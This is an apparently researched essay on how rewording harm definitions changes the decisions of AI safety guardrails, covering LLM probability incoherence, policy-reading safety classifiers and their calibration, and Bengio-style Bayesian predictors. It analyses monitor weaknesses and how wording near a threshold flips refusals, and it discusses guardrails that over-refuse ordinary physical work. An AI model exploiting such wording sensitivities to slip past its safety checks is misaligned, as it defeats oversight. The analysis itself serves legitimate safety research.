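The first five models gave the bad outcome a higher probability when the question named it. A guardrail built on one of them would be more cautious if its question were about injury rather than safety. A guardrail built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be more cautious if the question were about safety.

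People's probabilities for an event and its opposite, by contrast, usually add up to about 100 percent. Filbry and colleagues found larger discrepancies than most in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated a 35 percent probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88 percent probability that it would not. The second answer implies a 12 percent probability of one, about a third of the direct estimate.

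The discrepancy vanished when the scenario stated the relevant probability or made it easy to calculate. In 15 control questions, Cho and Koshiyama gave the models a figure, such as a 25 percent acceptance rate, or asked about simple chances, such as drawing a heart from a pack of cards. Every model's two answers added up to 100 percent. This suggests that the models can do the arithmetic, but they could copy or easily calculate the answers. A designer who supplied the base rate for chainsaw injuries might get coherent answers about injury, but when asked about serious injury, the model would still have to estimate what share of injuries are serious.

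Training can change the size and direction of these discrepancies. Cho and Koshiyama compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to answer users. The additional training lowered the Skew in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it by 15 to 41 points in all four pairs of Meta's Llama models. A company that updates the model behind its guardrail should therefore expect the effect of wording to change, even if it leaves every harm predicate unchanged.

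Translation had less effect on Skew than the choice of model. Across 17 models and six languages, the typical spread between models was 7.2 points, while the typical spread between languages for one model was 1.5 points. Some models varied more between languages. Mistral Small's Skew, for example, was +9.6 in English and +20.1 in Chinese. A stable Skew doesn't guarantee stable estimates, because Skew would stay the same if translating a question raised the probability of success by ten points and lowered the probability of failure by ten.

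Describing outcomes favourably or unfavourably can change a model's probabilities without changing its preferred answer. Imperatrice and colleagues offered Jev a choice between a certain outcome and a risky one with the same expected value, described either as gains or as losses. Jev nearly always chose the certain outcome. But in the original version of the problem, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability it assigned to the risky option by an average of 34 points. In an edited version, the same change lowered that probability by about 11 points.

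This would barely affect software that uses only the most probable answer, but a guardrail uses the probability itself, so its decision could change. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if Jev's probability is at least 80 percent. A drop from 83 to 77 percent sends the request to a person, even though automatic handling is still Jev's most probable answer.

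### Nested events and conjunctions

The containment rule is a simple test of whether a model can handle a narrower event. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found incoherent probability judgements in language models in 2024, though Filbry and colleagues point out that their test problems were simple and involved only two events.

Several newer models do well when the narrower event is a conjunction, "A and B", which can never be more probable than A alone. Cho and Koshiyama tested five models on this rule with 50 questions. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5 percent of the time and Mistral Large 10 percent.

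The same five models did much worse when the evidence changed instead of the event. As evidence for an outcome grows stronger, the estimated probability should keep rising, but in about 28 to 33 percent of the English tests it moved the wrong way. A guardrail using such a model might give a lower probability of harm after the user adds an alarming detail, even though the model applies the conjunction rule almost perfectly.

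Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a familiar conjunction problem in the style of Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. Jev had to choose whether a person was more likely to have a particular job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. It answered correctly in all 500 runs, but incorrectly in all 500 runs of an edited version with the same structure. It was confident on both versions, and assigned the wrong answer in the edited version an average probability of more than 97 percent.

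Imperatrice and colleagues then wrote 30 more conjunction problems that varied in subject, language, wording and grammar. Jev was wrong in 54 percent of 15,000 runs. It was always right on 11 of the problems and always wrong on nine. On two others, it went from always wrong to always right when the two options swapped places. Repeating a single problem hundreds of times would have shown almost none of this variation. Designers testing a predictor should therefore use many different predicates, even if they repeat each one fewer times.

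Jev's probabilities in this test are for which statement is the right answer to "which is more probable?", not for the events themselves. A model that fails this test might still give sensible estimates if asked for the probability of each event separately, although the failure gives little reason to expect that.

Filbry and colleagues nested events by numerical cutoff, which is closer to nesting them by severity. They gave each of ten questions six different cutoffs. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60 percent probability that Russia would control at least 70 percent of the Donbass region at the end of October 2026, and an 80 percent probability that it would control at least 75 percent. It also gave a higher probability that Nvidia's share price would close below $140 at some point in 2026 than that it would close below $150. Gemma made both errors too.

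Anyone who understands the questions would see that these answers are inconsistent when comparing them side by side. Tversky and Kahneman's students did not make this error with the runner's mile times, but they saw both cutoffs together, while the models answered each question in a new conversation.

### Why the results differ

The tests count failures in different ways, as the table shows.

| Test | How the model saw the descriptions | What counts as a failure | Failures |
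|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, o1-mini (Paleka and colleagues) | Separately | Guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 | 56% and 53% |
| One event implies another, o1-mini (Paleka and colleagues) | Separately | Guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 | 27% and 18% |
| Reworded prompts, two models (Dixon) | Separately | Estimates differ by more than a preset margin | 6% and 0% |
| Conjunctions in English, five models (Cho and Koshiyama) | Separately | Narrower event more probable | 0–10% |
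| Paraphrases, cutoffs and opposites, three models (Filbry and colleagues) | Separately | Any violation, however small | Mostly above 50% |
| The same tests, Gemini and Gemma (Filbry and colleagues) | In one conversation | Any violation, however small | 10% and 3% |
| 30 new conjunction problems, Jev (Imperatrice and colleagues) | As two options in one question | Choosing the narrower event | 54% |

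Paraphrase tests are harder to pass than nesting tests. Two paraphrases should have the same probability, so an error in either direction can cause a failure. In a nesting test, the narrower event only needs a probability no higher than the broader one's. If the correct probabilities are far apart, a model can make large errors and still put the two events in the right order. This probably explains why o1-mini failed at most about half as many nesting checks as paraphrase checks.

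The difference in probability between the events may also explain why Cho and Koshiyama found few conjunction errors while Filbry and colleagues found many errors with cutoffs. Adding a second condition often makes an event much less likely, but raising a cutoff from 70 to 75 percent of a region may hardly change the probability. The models in the cutoff study ran with some randomness, so two nearly equal estimates could easily come out in the wrong order. Filbry and colleagues also used six cutoffs, which make 15 pairs, and counted the whole series as a failure if any pair was in the wrong order.

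When the models saw the questions in the same conversation, Gemini's failure rate fell to 10 percent, and Gemma failed only one of 30 scenarios. Filbry and colleagues conclude that these models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that carries over from one conversation to the next.

A guardrail would usually benefit little from this ability, because it would normally query one harm predicate at a time. Consistency within a conversation is also weaker evidence than it appears. A model that gives 3 percent for "at least 1,000 deaths" can be perfectly consistent by repeating 3 percent for "four figures". If "four figures" had come first, it might have given 10 percent both times. The wording of the first question would then affect both answers, and a test that checked only for disagreement would miss it.

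Showing a model both statements together doesn't always prevent errors. Every conjunction problem gave Jev both options, and it still chose the wrong one more than half the time. This may be because Jev makes quick judgements without writing out its reasoning, while Gemini and Gemma could reason before answering. But the two studies used different problems, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

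Filbry and colleagues isolated it in another experiment, where models had to identify an invented protein from laboratory results. The prompt gave every probability needed for the calculation. In one example, the correct answer was 96.7 percent for one protein and 3.3 percent for another. Gemma gave 64.3 and 35.7 percent without reasoning, but the exact figures with it.

Reasoning was no longer enough when the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Gemini correctly decided that it needed a computer simulation, but it could not run one and gave results as if it had. It gave one protein a probability of about 85 percent, when the correct probability was 26 percent. Once it could run code, its answers were nearly right.

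Prompts that ask for harm estimates lack the kind of information that made the protein problem solvable. A prompt about cutting down a tree doesn't include the probability of every possible accident, and a model can't calculate those probabilities from what the prompt does include. Reasoning may help a model notice that a serious injury must be rarer than an injury, but it will help much less with judging whether one injury in four or one in eight is serious. Models that reason are also still inconsistent across conversations. Gemini and Gemma were both reasoning when they gave different probabilities for the India–Pakistan death toll.

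### Graded harms

None of these studies reports separate results for pairs such as "injured" and "seriously injured", or "crime" and "violent crime". The closest tests use numerical cutoffs, which are more precise than "serious", and conjunctions, which resemble "a crime that is also violent". These tests suggest that a predictor built on a current language model will usually give the narrower harm a lower probability, but may get the order wrong when the two events are close or the wording is unfamiliar.

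They give almost no evidence about the size of the drop, and a refusal threshold depends on that size. Testing it would require harms for which the share of severe cases is known, such as the British road injuries. For a car occupant, estimates of 4 percent for an injury and 3 percent for a serious or fatal one would pass every nesting test in the table, although the second should be about 0.7 percent.

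Most of the questions also concern much more likely events. Cho and Koshiyama chose scenarios with plausible probabilities between 20 and 80 percent, and required whole-number answers. A model would therefore have to round the 0.5 percent chance of serious injury in the chainsaw example to 0 or 1 percent, and a probability of 0 has no finite log-odds. An average Skew of ten points near 50 percent also doesn't show how large the discrepancy would be near 1 percent, where ten points is ten times the probability itself.

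The inconsistency between conversations is a particular problem for the relative refusal rule. A wording effect that shifts both log-odds equally cancels out, but random variation between the estimates with and without the answer doesn't. Suppose the answer has no effect on the risk, but the model happens to give 3 percent without it and 5 percent with it. The log-odds rise by 0.53, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 withholds a harmless answer. Asking both questions in one conversation would probably reduce this variation, but a model that repeats its first estimate to stay consistent could miss a real increase in risk.

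## Safety classifiers that read a written harm policy

Companies already use AI systems that apply a written definition of harm, but these systems classify texts rather than predict events. A *safety classifier* takes a message or an AI's answer and returns a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a score that software compares with a cut-off. Some classifiers also take the policy as an input, which makes them the deployed systems most similar to a predictor with a harm predicate. In several experiments, researchers have reworded such policies while keeping the judged texts the same.

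### From a policy to a verdict

Older safety classifiers learn a harm policy from labeled examples instead of reading it. Developers label thousands of texts under the policy and train the classifier to reproduce the labels, so a new definition of harm requires new labels and more training. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* lists Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma among the models with built-in definitions of what is unsafe.

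gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, takes a policy and a text together. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a conclusion, which developers can use as they like. A gaming forum could write its own policy on posts about cheating and revise it without retraining anything. The user guide recommends including definitions, criteria and four to six short examples near the boundary, with an output of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person.

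OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a harder test, in which a model is given several policies at once and a text counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy. The larger model succeeded on 46.3 percent of texts and the smaller one on 43.6 percent. This measure is strict, since a model that was right 90 percent of the time on each of seven policies would score only about 48 percent if its errors were independent.

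*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses several language model calls to judge whether an answer is safe. The system first searches the policy documents for passages relevant to the answer. One model then writes an argument that the answer is dangerous, another writes a defense of it, and a third gives it 1 to 3 points for breaking the policy and 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

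Suleymanov and colleagues tested whether CourtGuard could follow a new policy by replacing its safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism. CourtGuard and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard each classified 90 of 100 edits correctly, and the ordinary model underlying gpt-oss-safeguard classified 86 correctly. A difference of four edits is too small to show much. Vandalism is also a familiar idea, so a model could probably do well without relying much on the written rules.

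### From word probabilities to a score

Many classifiers answer with a single word, and their probabilities for that word provide a score. Before a language model writes each *token* (a word or part of one), it gives every possible token a number called a *logit*, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, calculate the score from the logits z of the two possible answers:

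score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

If a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 60 percent, "safe" 15 percent and other tokens the rest, the score is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15), or 0.8. Software would block the text with a cut-off of 0.5 but allow it with a cut-off of 0.9. The same formula works for "yes" and "no". The log-odds of the score equal the difference between the two words' logits, z_unsafe − z_safe. The score therefore has the same mathematical form as a probability of harm, although it comes from a choice between two words.

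Reasoning before answering can make a classifier's score much less useful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines classifiers for images and text, including one that writes out its reasoning first. That classifier's scores were at zero or one 99.8 percent of the time, presumably because the reasoning had already settled the verdict, which left almost no room to adjust the cut-off. When it was allowed to wrongly flag only 1 percent of harmless content, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons before it answers, so scores calculated from its final token may well have the same problem.

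### The same policy in other words

The most careful rewording experiment is by Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They gave general-purpose language models a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, and asked whether the agent had behaved safely. They rearranged the policy's sentences, replaced phrases such as "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved the exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite kept the policy's meaning.

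A model sometimes changes its verdict when it is given the same prompt twice. Weng and colleagues measured how often this happened and subtracted that rate from the rate of change after a rewrite. A negative figure in the middle columns below means verdicts changed less often after the rewrite than on identical reruns.

| Model | Changes on identical reruns | Extra changes after equivalent rewrites | Extra changes after "must not" became "should avoid" | All changes from a strict to a lenient policy |
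|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 1.0 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 4.9 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | −2.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 6.1 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 1.2 points | 59.0% |

Rewording the policy without changing its meaning clearly affected three of the five models. The largest effects from a single kind of rewrite were 10.4 points for Gemini, from changing the sentence structure, and 9.1 points for DeepSeek, from moving the exceptions to the front. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, showed no effect beyond its ordinary variation.

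A changed verdict can be an improvement. In one case, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge called the refusal unsafe in every run under the original policy. When the exceptions came first, the judge called the refusal safe, which seems correct, although the exceptions had nothing to do with the case.

The wordings that mattered also differed between models, and any two models had little overlap in the cases where their verdicts changed. When Weng and colleagues started from a different policy, GPT-5.4 mini went from the least sensitive of the four smaller models to the most sensitive. A designer therefore can't assume that a wording that is stable for one model and policy will be stable for others.

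Rewording the instructions around a policy can also change a classifier's verdicts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the judge gave more verdicts of "harmful" when prompts called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they called it a "senior AI safety evaluator".

### Stricter and narrower policies

The last column of the table comes from deliberately changing the policy from strict to lenient. The lenient version covered the same risks but used weaker language, such as "clear and significant violations" instead of "any violation". Across the five models, 515 verdicts changed from unsafe to safe, as a more lenient policy would require, and one changed from safe to unsafe.

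Weng and colleagues conclude that these models respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. This does not fit well with their strict-to-lenient results, where switching from a strict policy to a lenient one had at least three times the effect of any rewrite that kept the meaning. Their conclusion fits small edits better. Changing "must not" to "should avoid" weakens a rule, but it had about as little effect as the rewrites that kept the meaning. Adding "serious" to a one-sentence harm predicate may be more like that small edit than like replacing a whole policy.

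Switching from the strict to the lenient policy may also have changed too many verdicts. Human annotators had labeled the transcripts under a strict and a lenient standard, and Weng and colleagues chose their main sample so that the two labels differed for half of it. If the 200 transcripts in this test had the same split, about 100 verdicts should have changed, but 141 of DeepSeek's did. This is only a rough check, because the annotators' standards weren't identical to the policies in the experiment.

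Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took texts that broke at least one rule in a policy and deleted only the rules they broke, so the correct verdict for every text was clearly "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, correctly changed its verdict to safe in 64 percent of cases, and in 82 percent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specially trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36 percent.

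When Li and colleagues removed every rule, the models mostly answered "safe", so the policy had some effect on their answers. They may have treated the list as a signal to look for bad content, whatever the rules prohibited. Where some rules remained, they might also have applied to a text without the labels showing it. A predictor that paid too little attention to the wording of its harm definition would still count grazed knees after its designers changed "injured" to "seriously injured".

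Ordinary accuracy tests can hide this fault. DynaGuard was the most accurate of four models on policies in their original order, at 81.7 percent, but fell to 74.2 percent when Li and colleagues shuffled the rules. *SingGuard* (2026) attributes such failures to learned shortcuts that link familiar kinds of content to fixed labels. To prevent them, it trains classifiers on the same text under different policies, with the label worked out again for each policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a test for image classifiers that pairs one image with two policies requiring opposite verdicts. A classifier gets credit only if both verdicts are right, so one that blocks everything gets none, even though half of its verdicts are correct.

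Changing the level of severity is most like changing "injury" to "serious injury". Ding and colleagues graded 4,000 texts on a five-level scale from benign to extreme and tested classifiers under three definitions of "unsafe". The strict definition covered everything that wasn't benign, and the loose one covered only the two most severe grades. They measured performance with *F1*, which combines the share of unsafe texts a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. On user messages, the F1 of the classifier Qwen3Guard fell by 19.2 percent from the strict definition to the loose one, even with a cut-off chosen separately for each.

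Part of that fall comes from the mix of texts, half of which were unsafe under the strict definition but only a quarter under the loose one. A classifier that always caught 90 percent of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 10 percent of safe ones would see its F1 fall from 0.90 to 0.82 for this reason alone. The rest of Qwen3Guard's fall suggests that its score is a poor guide to severity. A text that is clearly a violation, but a mild one, can score high, and raising the cut-off won't remove it.

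### Longer policies and more examples

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of wordier phrasing separately from the effect of added content. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, sort 2,115 playlist requests that people had written on a music platform into categories such as hate and self-harm. Accuracy was lowest with a wordier version of the policy and highest with a version that used bullet points and sections. But average accuracy rose as the researchers gradually added facts and examples to the policy, though not evenly across categories.

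Two of their versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had almost the same accuracy, at 78.90 and 78.97 percent, but produced different verdicts on some of the same texts. A company that compared only the averages would conclude that the edit made no difference, even though some users' requests would be allowed under one version and blocked under the other.

Adding OpenAI's usage policies to an existing safety policy raised CourtGuard's accuracy on one set of texts from 84.0 to 88.7 percent. But the added document contained new rules, so this isn't evidence that a longer description of the same harm works better. Based on early testing, OpenAI suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens for gpt-oss-safeguard. It also reports that adding further policies reduces accuracy slightly.

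### Calibration against labels

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested the scores of nine classifiers on 12 datasets. They grouped verdicts by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were correct. If a classifier is 95 percent confident in each of 100 verdicts and 80 are correct, the gap is 15 points. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap across groups, weighted by group size.

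For user messages, the average error ranged from 14.4 points for the classifier WildGuard to 28.5 for the original Llama Guard. Several models assigned more than 90 percent confidence to most of their verdicts, which was higher than their accuracy justified.

Some newer classifiers do better. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error of 8.75 points for its own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, and finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard classify well but have less reliable confidence. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a classifier that returned only a label had an error of 4.3 points. *Temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by the same number, reduced this to 1.5 points. Dividing by 2 would turn a score of 0.98 into 0.875. Verdicts at a cut-off of 0.5 would stay the same, but a text with that score would no longer be flagged at a cut-off of 0.9.

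A low calibration error is only weak evidence that scores near a 1 percent refusal threshold are accurate. Scores of 0.01 and 0.09 for "unsafe" both mean a "safe" verdict with more than 90 percent confidence. If the researchers group verdicts into ten equal ranges of confidence, both scores fall in the same range, so the average could look good even if the classifier couldn't tell the two levels of risk apart.

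### Why a category score is not a probability of harm

These calibration figures compare scores with the labels annotators gave to texts. If a classifier is well calibrated for a policy on violent content, about 80 of every 100 texts it scores at 0.8 break that policy. The figures don't measure how often violence follows such texts.

A newspaper report of a murder might score 0.9 under a policy that covers descriptions of violence, although almost nobody becomes violent after reading it. A message that gives a man his former wife's new address might score 0.05 because it contains nothing violent, yet it could greatly raise the probability that he attacks her. Any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order would still rank the report above the message, so it couldn't turn the scores into probabilities of violence.

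Ding and colleagues trained their own classifier to rate severity from 0 to 100. A rating of 70 puts a text in the second most severe grade and doesn't represent a 70 percent probability.

A classifier's score also doesn't by itself compare answering with withholding the answer. Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 blank replies to safe and unsafe requests and asked whether the replies were safe. The average probability of "safe" was 62.9 percent after safe requests but only 16.4 percent after unsafe ones. This is a mistake for a classifier of replies, because a blank reply contains nothing harmful. A predictor of harm, however, could reasonably give a higher probability after the unsafe requests, since the people who made them may be more dangerous. The relative refusal rule would then subtract that background risk.

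Some policies do refer to future events. OpenAI's sample policy for teenagers covers activities that "could realistically cause physical injury", and CourtGuard's score for practical danger depends partly on how hard it would be to act on an answer. But a high score under OpenAI's policy means an activity probably belongs in the category, even if most people who try it come to no harm. CourtGuard's score has only three levels, and none corresponds to a stated frequency of harm.

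The rewording experiments are still relevant to predictors, because a predictor built from a language model would also have to interpret a written definition. But the share of verdicts that change doesn't measure how far a probability would move. Whether a verdict changes depends on how close the original score was to the cut-off, as well as on how far the score moved.

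## Vague harm words and whether a Bayesian predictor would be immune

Today's language models and classifiers give answers that change with the wording, but they are not what Bengio and his collaborators ultimately want to build. Their predictor would approximate a *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that results from weighting every theory by its initial plausibility and by how well it explains the data. One might expect such a predictor to be immune to wording effects. The argument for this has three premises:

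1. The predictor's estimates are coherent.
2. The two wordings name the same event.
3. The predictor knows that they do.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. Two descriptions can have different probabilities only if one could be true while the other is false, and a predictor that knows they name the same event rules this out. But each premise can fail, and vague words cause problems even for a predictor that reasons perfectly.

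### Coherence in the trained system

The exact posterior is coherent by definition, but designers would use a neural network that approximates it. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that this network will never be fully consistent. They assume that, as training continues, its estimates fall within an ever smaller margin of the posterior, except on an ever smaller share of questions.

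A small margin can matter a lot for rare harms. Suppose the margin is 0.1 percentage points and the exact posterior probability of a harm is 0.5 percent under both wordings. The network could return 0.4 percent for one wording and 0.6 percent for the other, which fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 percent refusal threshold.

The paper also sets a standard, *epistemic caution*, meant to exclude confident errors. For low probabilities, the predictor fails at a chosen level ρ (rho) if its estimate is below ρ/2 while the posterior is above ρ. Underestimating a harm by less than a factor of two therefore never counts as a failure. For example, if the posterior is 0.55 percent, an estimate of 0.3 percent passes at every level, because failing would require a ρ both above 0.6 percent and below 0.55 percent. This is reasonable for a test of confident errors, but a wording change that shifts the estimate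 this much can easily change whether the AI refuses.

Bengio and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds to allow for such errors. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 percent would make the guardrail withhold the answer in this example under both wordings. But for another answer with a posterior of 0.4 percent, the estimate could be 0.3 percent under one wording and 0.5 percent under the other, so the guardrail would withhold it only under the second. The lower threshold prevents some dangerous releases, but the wording can still change whether the guardrail withholds an answer near the threshold.

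### Learning that two sentences agree

Even a perfectly coherent predictor can be uncertain whether two sentences mean the same thing. The 2026 design gives each sentence its own variable, so the predictor has to learn from data that "someone is injured" and "at least one person sustains an injury" are always true together.

Until it has learned this completely, coherence only limits the gap between the two probabilities:

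|P(A) − P(B)| ≤ P(exactly one of A and B is true)

If the predictor is 99.9 percent sure that two wordings agree in a particular case, it can still coherently put the probability of harm at 0.45 percent under one wording and 0.55 percent under the other.

The design builds in the logic of "and", "or" and "not". If designers define harm as "someone is injured *and* someone is seriously injured", the exact posterior probability of this can't be higher than that of "someone is injured". If they write only "someone is seriously injured", this limit holds only to the extent that the predictor has learned that serious injuries are injuries.

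Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar problem with causal models, which are programs in their design. Two programs can describe the same causes and effects, and Bengio and colleagues write that the predictor must learn which programs are equivalent because equivalence can be hard to see.

For sentences, the paper requires *semantic coverage*, which means that a predictor doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading of a sentence unless the data logically require it, and that it treats any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty. The paper assumes that a predictor with enough data and computing power will have this property for the kinds of statements that matter.

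The support for this assumption is informal. Existing language models understand language well, and Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor would too, since its probabilities for statements could in principle be used to predict the next word in a text. They acknowledge that they haven't tested whether current training methods achieve this. Existing models often give different probabilities to paraphrases, so their skill with language is weak evidence that a predictor would treat paraphrases alike.

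Semantic coverage is also too weak a condition to support the immunity argument. A predictor could give the intended reading half of the weight under one wording and a fifth under another. It would satisfy the definition both times, because it never confidently excludes that reading, but it would still return different probabilities.

### Semantic anchoring

Bengio and colleagues' main reply is that the data will tie each sentence to its ordinary meaning, which they call *semantic anchoring*. Most training records state that somebody claimed something, and the design requires the predictor to consider the possibility that the person made the claim because it is true. The variable for "a man was injured at the sawmill" would therefore have to help explain a newspaper report, a hospital record, a colleague's account in another language and a later denial by the sawmill's owner.

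Suppose the predictor wrongly took "injured" to mean "bleeding". It would then need a separate explanation for every report that calls a sprained ankle an injury. Those explanations make the theory longer, and the posterior gives more weight to short theories that explain a lot. Paraphrases and translations are further evidence against the wrong meaning, because one shared meaning explains them all more simply than several unrelated ones.

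This is a good reason to expect a well-trained predictor to treat "someone is injured" and "at least one person sustains an injury" alike, but it is less reassuring about rare cases. If two meanings of "injury" differ only in whether frostbite counts, few records will provide evidence for one over the other. There may be even less evidence about when an AI "meaningfully" reduces people's ability to shut it down, since there are few accepted examples.

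Anchoring can also give near-synonyms different meanings. If people use "severe" for somewhat worse injuries than "serious", a predictor that explains its data well should learn the difference. A designer who swaps the words for style would then get a different estimate because the predictor has correctly learned how people use them.

The paper also argues that where anchoring is weak, the predictor should be uncertain about the meaning, and a dangerous reading should then make the guardrail more likely to withhold the answer. The size of this effect depends on the weight the predictor gives that reading, which can change with the wording. Under the relative refusal rule, a reading that covers common, mild harm can also hide an increase in the risk of rare, severe harm, as minor injuries did in the gutter example.

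### Three readings of "seriously injured"

Suppose someone asks how to get a piano down a flight of stairs, and the harm predicate is "someone is seriously injured". Suppose also that the predictor assigns weights to three readings of this predicate, and that the weights change if "seriously" is replaced with "severely".

| Reading | Probability | Weight for "seriously injured" | Weight for "severely injured" |
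|---|---|---|---|
| Someone spends a night in hospital | 0.4% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Someone breaks a bone or gets a deep cut | 1.0% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Someone is permanently disabled | 0.05% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A Bayesian predictor averages over what it doesn't know, so it multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results:

"seriously injured": 0.5 × 0.4% + 0.3 × 1.0% + 0.2 × 0.05% = 0.51%

"severely injured": 0.3 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 1.0% + 0.5 × 0.05% = 0.345%

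With a refusal threshold of 0.5 percent, the guardrail withholds the answer when the harm definition uses "seriously" and releases it when the definition uses "severely". The predictor is coherent and has made no mistake about pianos. The immunity argument fails here because the two phrases don't clearly name the same event.

A much smaller change could also reverse the decision. If the predictor moved two percentage points of weight from the broken bone to the permanent disability, the estimate for "seriously injured" would fall to about 0.49 percent.

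More data about accidents wouldn't settle the theories' weights. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior converges on the true theory given enough independent observations, but the proof requires the theories to make different predictions about those observations. Suppose two theories make the same predictions about every fall and fracture, and differ only on whether a broken wrist is "serious". Bayes' rule then never changes the ratio of their weights, no matter how many accidents the predictor learns about.

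Data about language would help by showing how people use the word. But if people use it in different ways, the predictor will correctly learn this and keep separate weights on the readings. Knowing what the designer meant would also help, but the 2026 paper classes intentions among the things a predictor can only infer.

The designer may never have had an exact boundary in mind. If the piano only breaks somebody's finger, there may be no further fact that makes "someone is seriously injured" true or false. The 2026 design requires every statement to describe a determinate property of the world, and Bengio and colleagues say their accuracy argument covers only determinate claims. The argument therefore only partly covers many ordinary harm words.

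Vagueness also makes the estimate hard to check. In 10,000 such piano moves, we would expect about 40 nights in hospital, 100 broken bones or deep cuts, and 5 permanent disabilities. The estimate of 0.51 percent corresponds to 51 serious injuries, which matches none of these counts. It would match the number of cases judged "serious" if a randomly chosen assessor judged each case, and half the assessors used the hospital reading, three in ten the broken bone reading, and the rest the disability reading. In that sense, the average is a prediction of how often people will apply the word, which may not be what a designer wants to limit.

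### Averaging or acting on the most dangerous reading

A guardrail doesn't have to average the probability of harm across interpretations. The 2025 plan by Bengio and colleagues describes several ways to handle ambiguity and doesn't choose between them. One passage proposes estimating that average, the expected probability of harm. Another proposes a warning whenever harm is plausible under "any reasonable interpretation" of the safety goals. The plan's step-by-step check uses the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation.

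The table applies these rules to the piano question. It also includes the 2024 paper's method for independent data, applied to readings instead of theories, and a version of the most-dangerous-reading rule that ignores readings with less than a quarter of the weight.

| Probability the guardrail uses | "Seriously injured" | "Severely injured" | Decisions at a threshold of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
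| Average over the readings | 0.51% | 0.345% | Withholds, releases |
| Most dangerous of the three readings | 1.0% | 1.0% | Withholds both times |
| At least one reading comes true | 1.0–1.45% | 1.0–1.45% | Withholds both times |
| Reading with the largest product of weight and probability | 1.0% | 1.0% | Withholds both times |
| Most dangerous reading with a weight of at least 0.25 | 1.0% | 0.4% | Withholds, releases |

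Acting on the most dangerous reading solves the problem in this example. The probability of a broken bone or deep cut is 1.0 percent whichever adverb the designer uses, so changing the weights has no effect. The probability that at least one reading comes true doesn't depend on the adverb either. It is 1.0 percent if the other two kinds of harm always involve a broken bone or deep cut, and 1.45 percent if the three kinds never occur together.

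Using the most dangerous reading makes the guardrail's decisions more stable but leads to more refusals. That reading always has a probability at least as high as the average, so a guardrail that uses it withholds everything it would withhold under averaging at the same threshold, and often more. If every probability in the piano example were 40 percent lower, the averages would be about 0.31 and 0.21 percent, and a guardrail that used them would release the answer under both wordings. The most dangerous reading would still have a probability of 0.6 percent, so a guardrail that used it would refuse under both.

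Which readings the guardrail considers also matters a great deal. Someone could read "injured" to include sore muscles, which are almost certain after moving a piano. If designers let the guardrail act on this reading, it would refuse to give advice about most physical work. So they need some standard for a "reasonable" or "plausible" reading, and the wording can affect which readings meet it.

In the last row of the table, the minimum weight is 0.25, so the broken bone reading counts for "seriously injured", where its weight is 0.3, but not for "severely injured", where its weight is 0.2. Changing "seriously" to "severely" therefore lowers the probability the guardrail uses from 1.0 to 0.4 percent. This is a larger change than averaging produced, because a reading near the minimum either counts fully or doesn't count at all. With a minimum of 0.1, all three readings would count under both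 wordings and the difference would disappear.

The product rule has no such minimum, but changing the weights can also change its result. If the weights were 0.6 for the night in hospital and 0.2 for each of the others, the hospital reading would have the largest product. The guardrail would use that reading's probability of 0.4 percent and release the answer. The 2024 paper's guarantee for this method wouldn't help, because it depends on data eventually identifying the true theory, and accident data can't identify the right reading.

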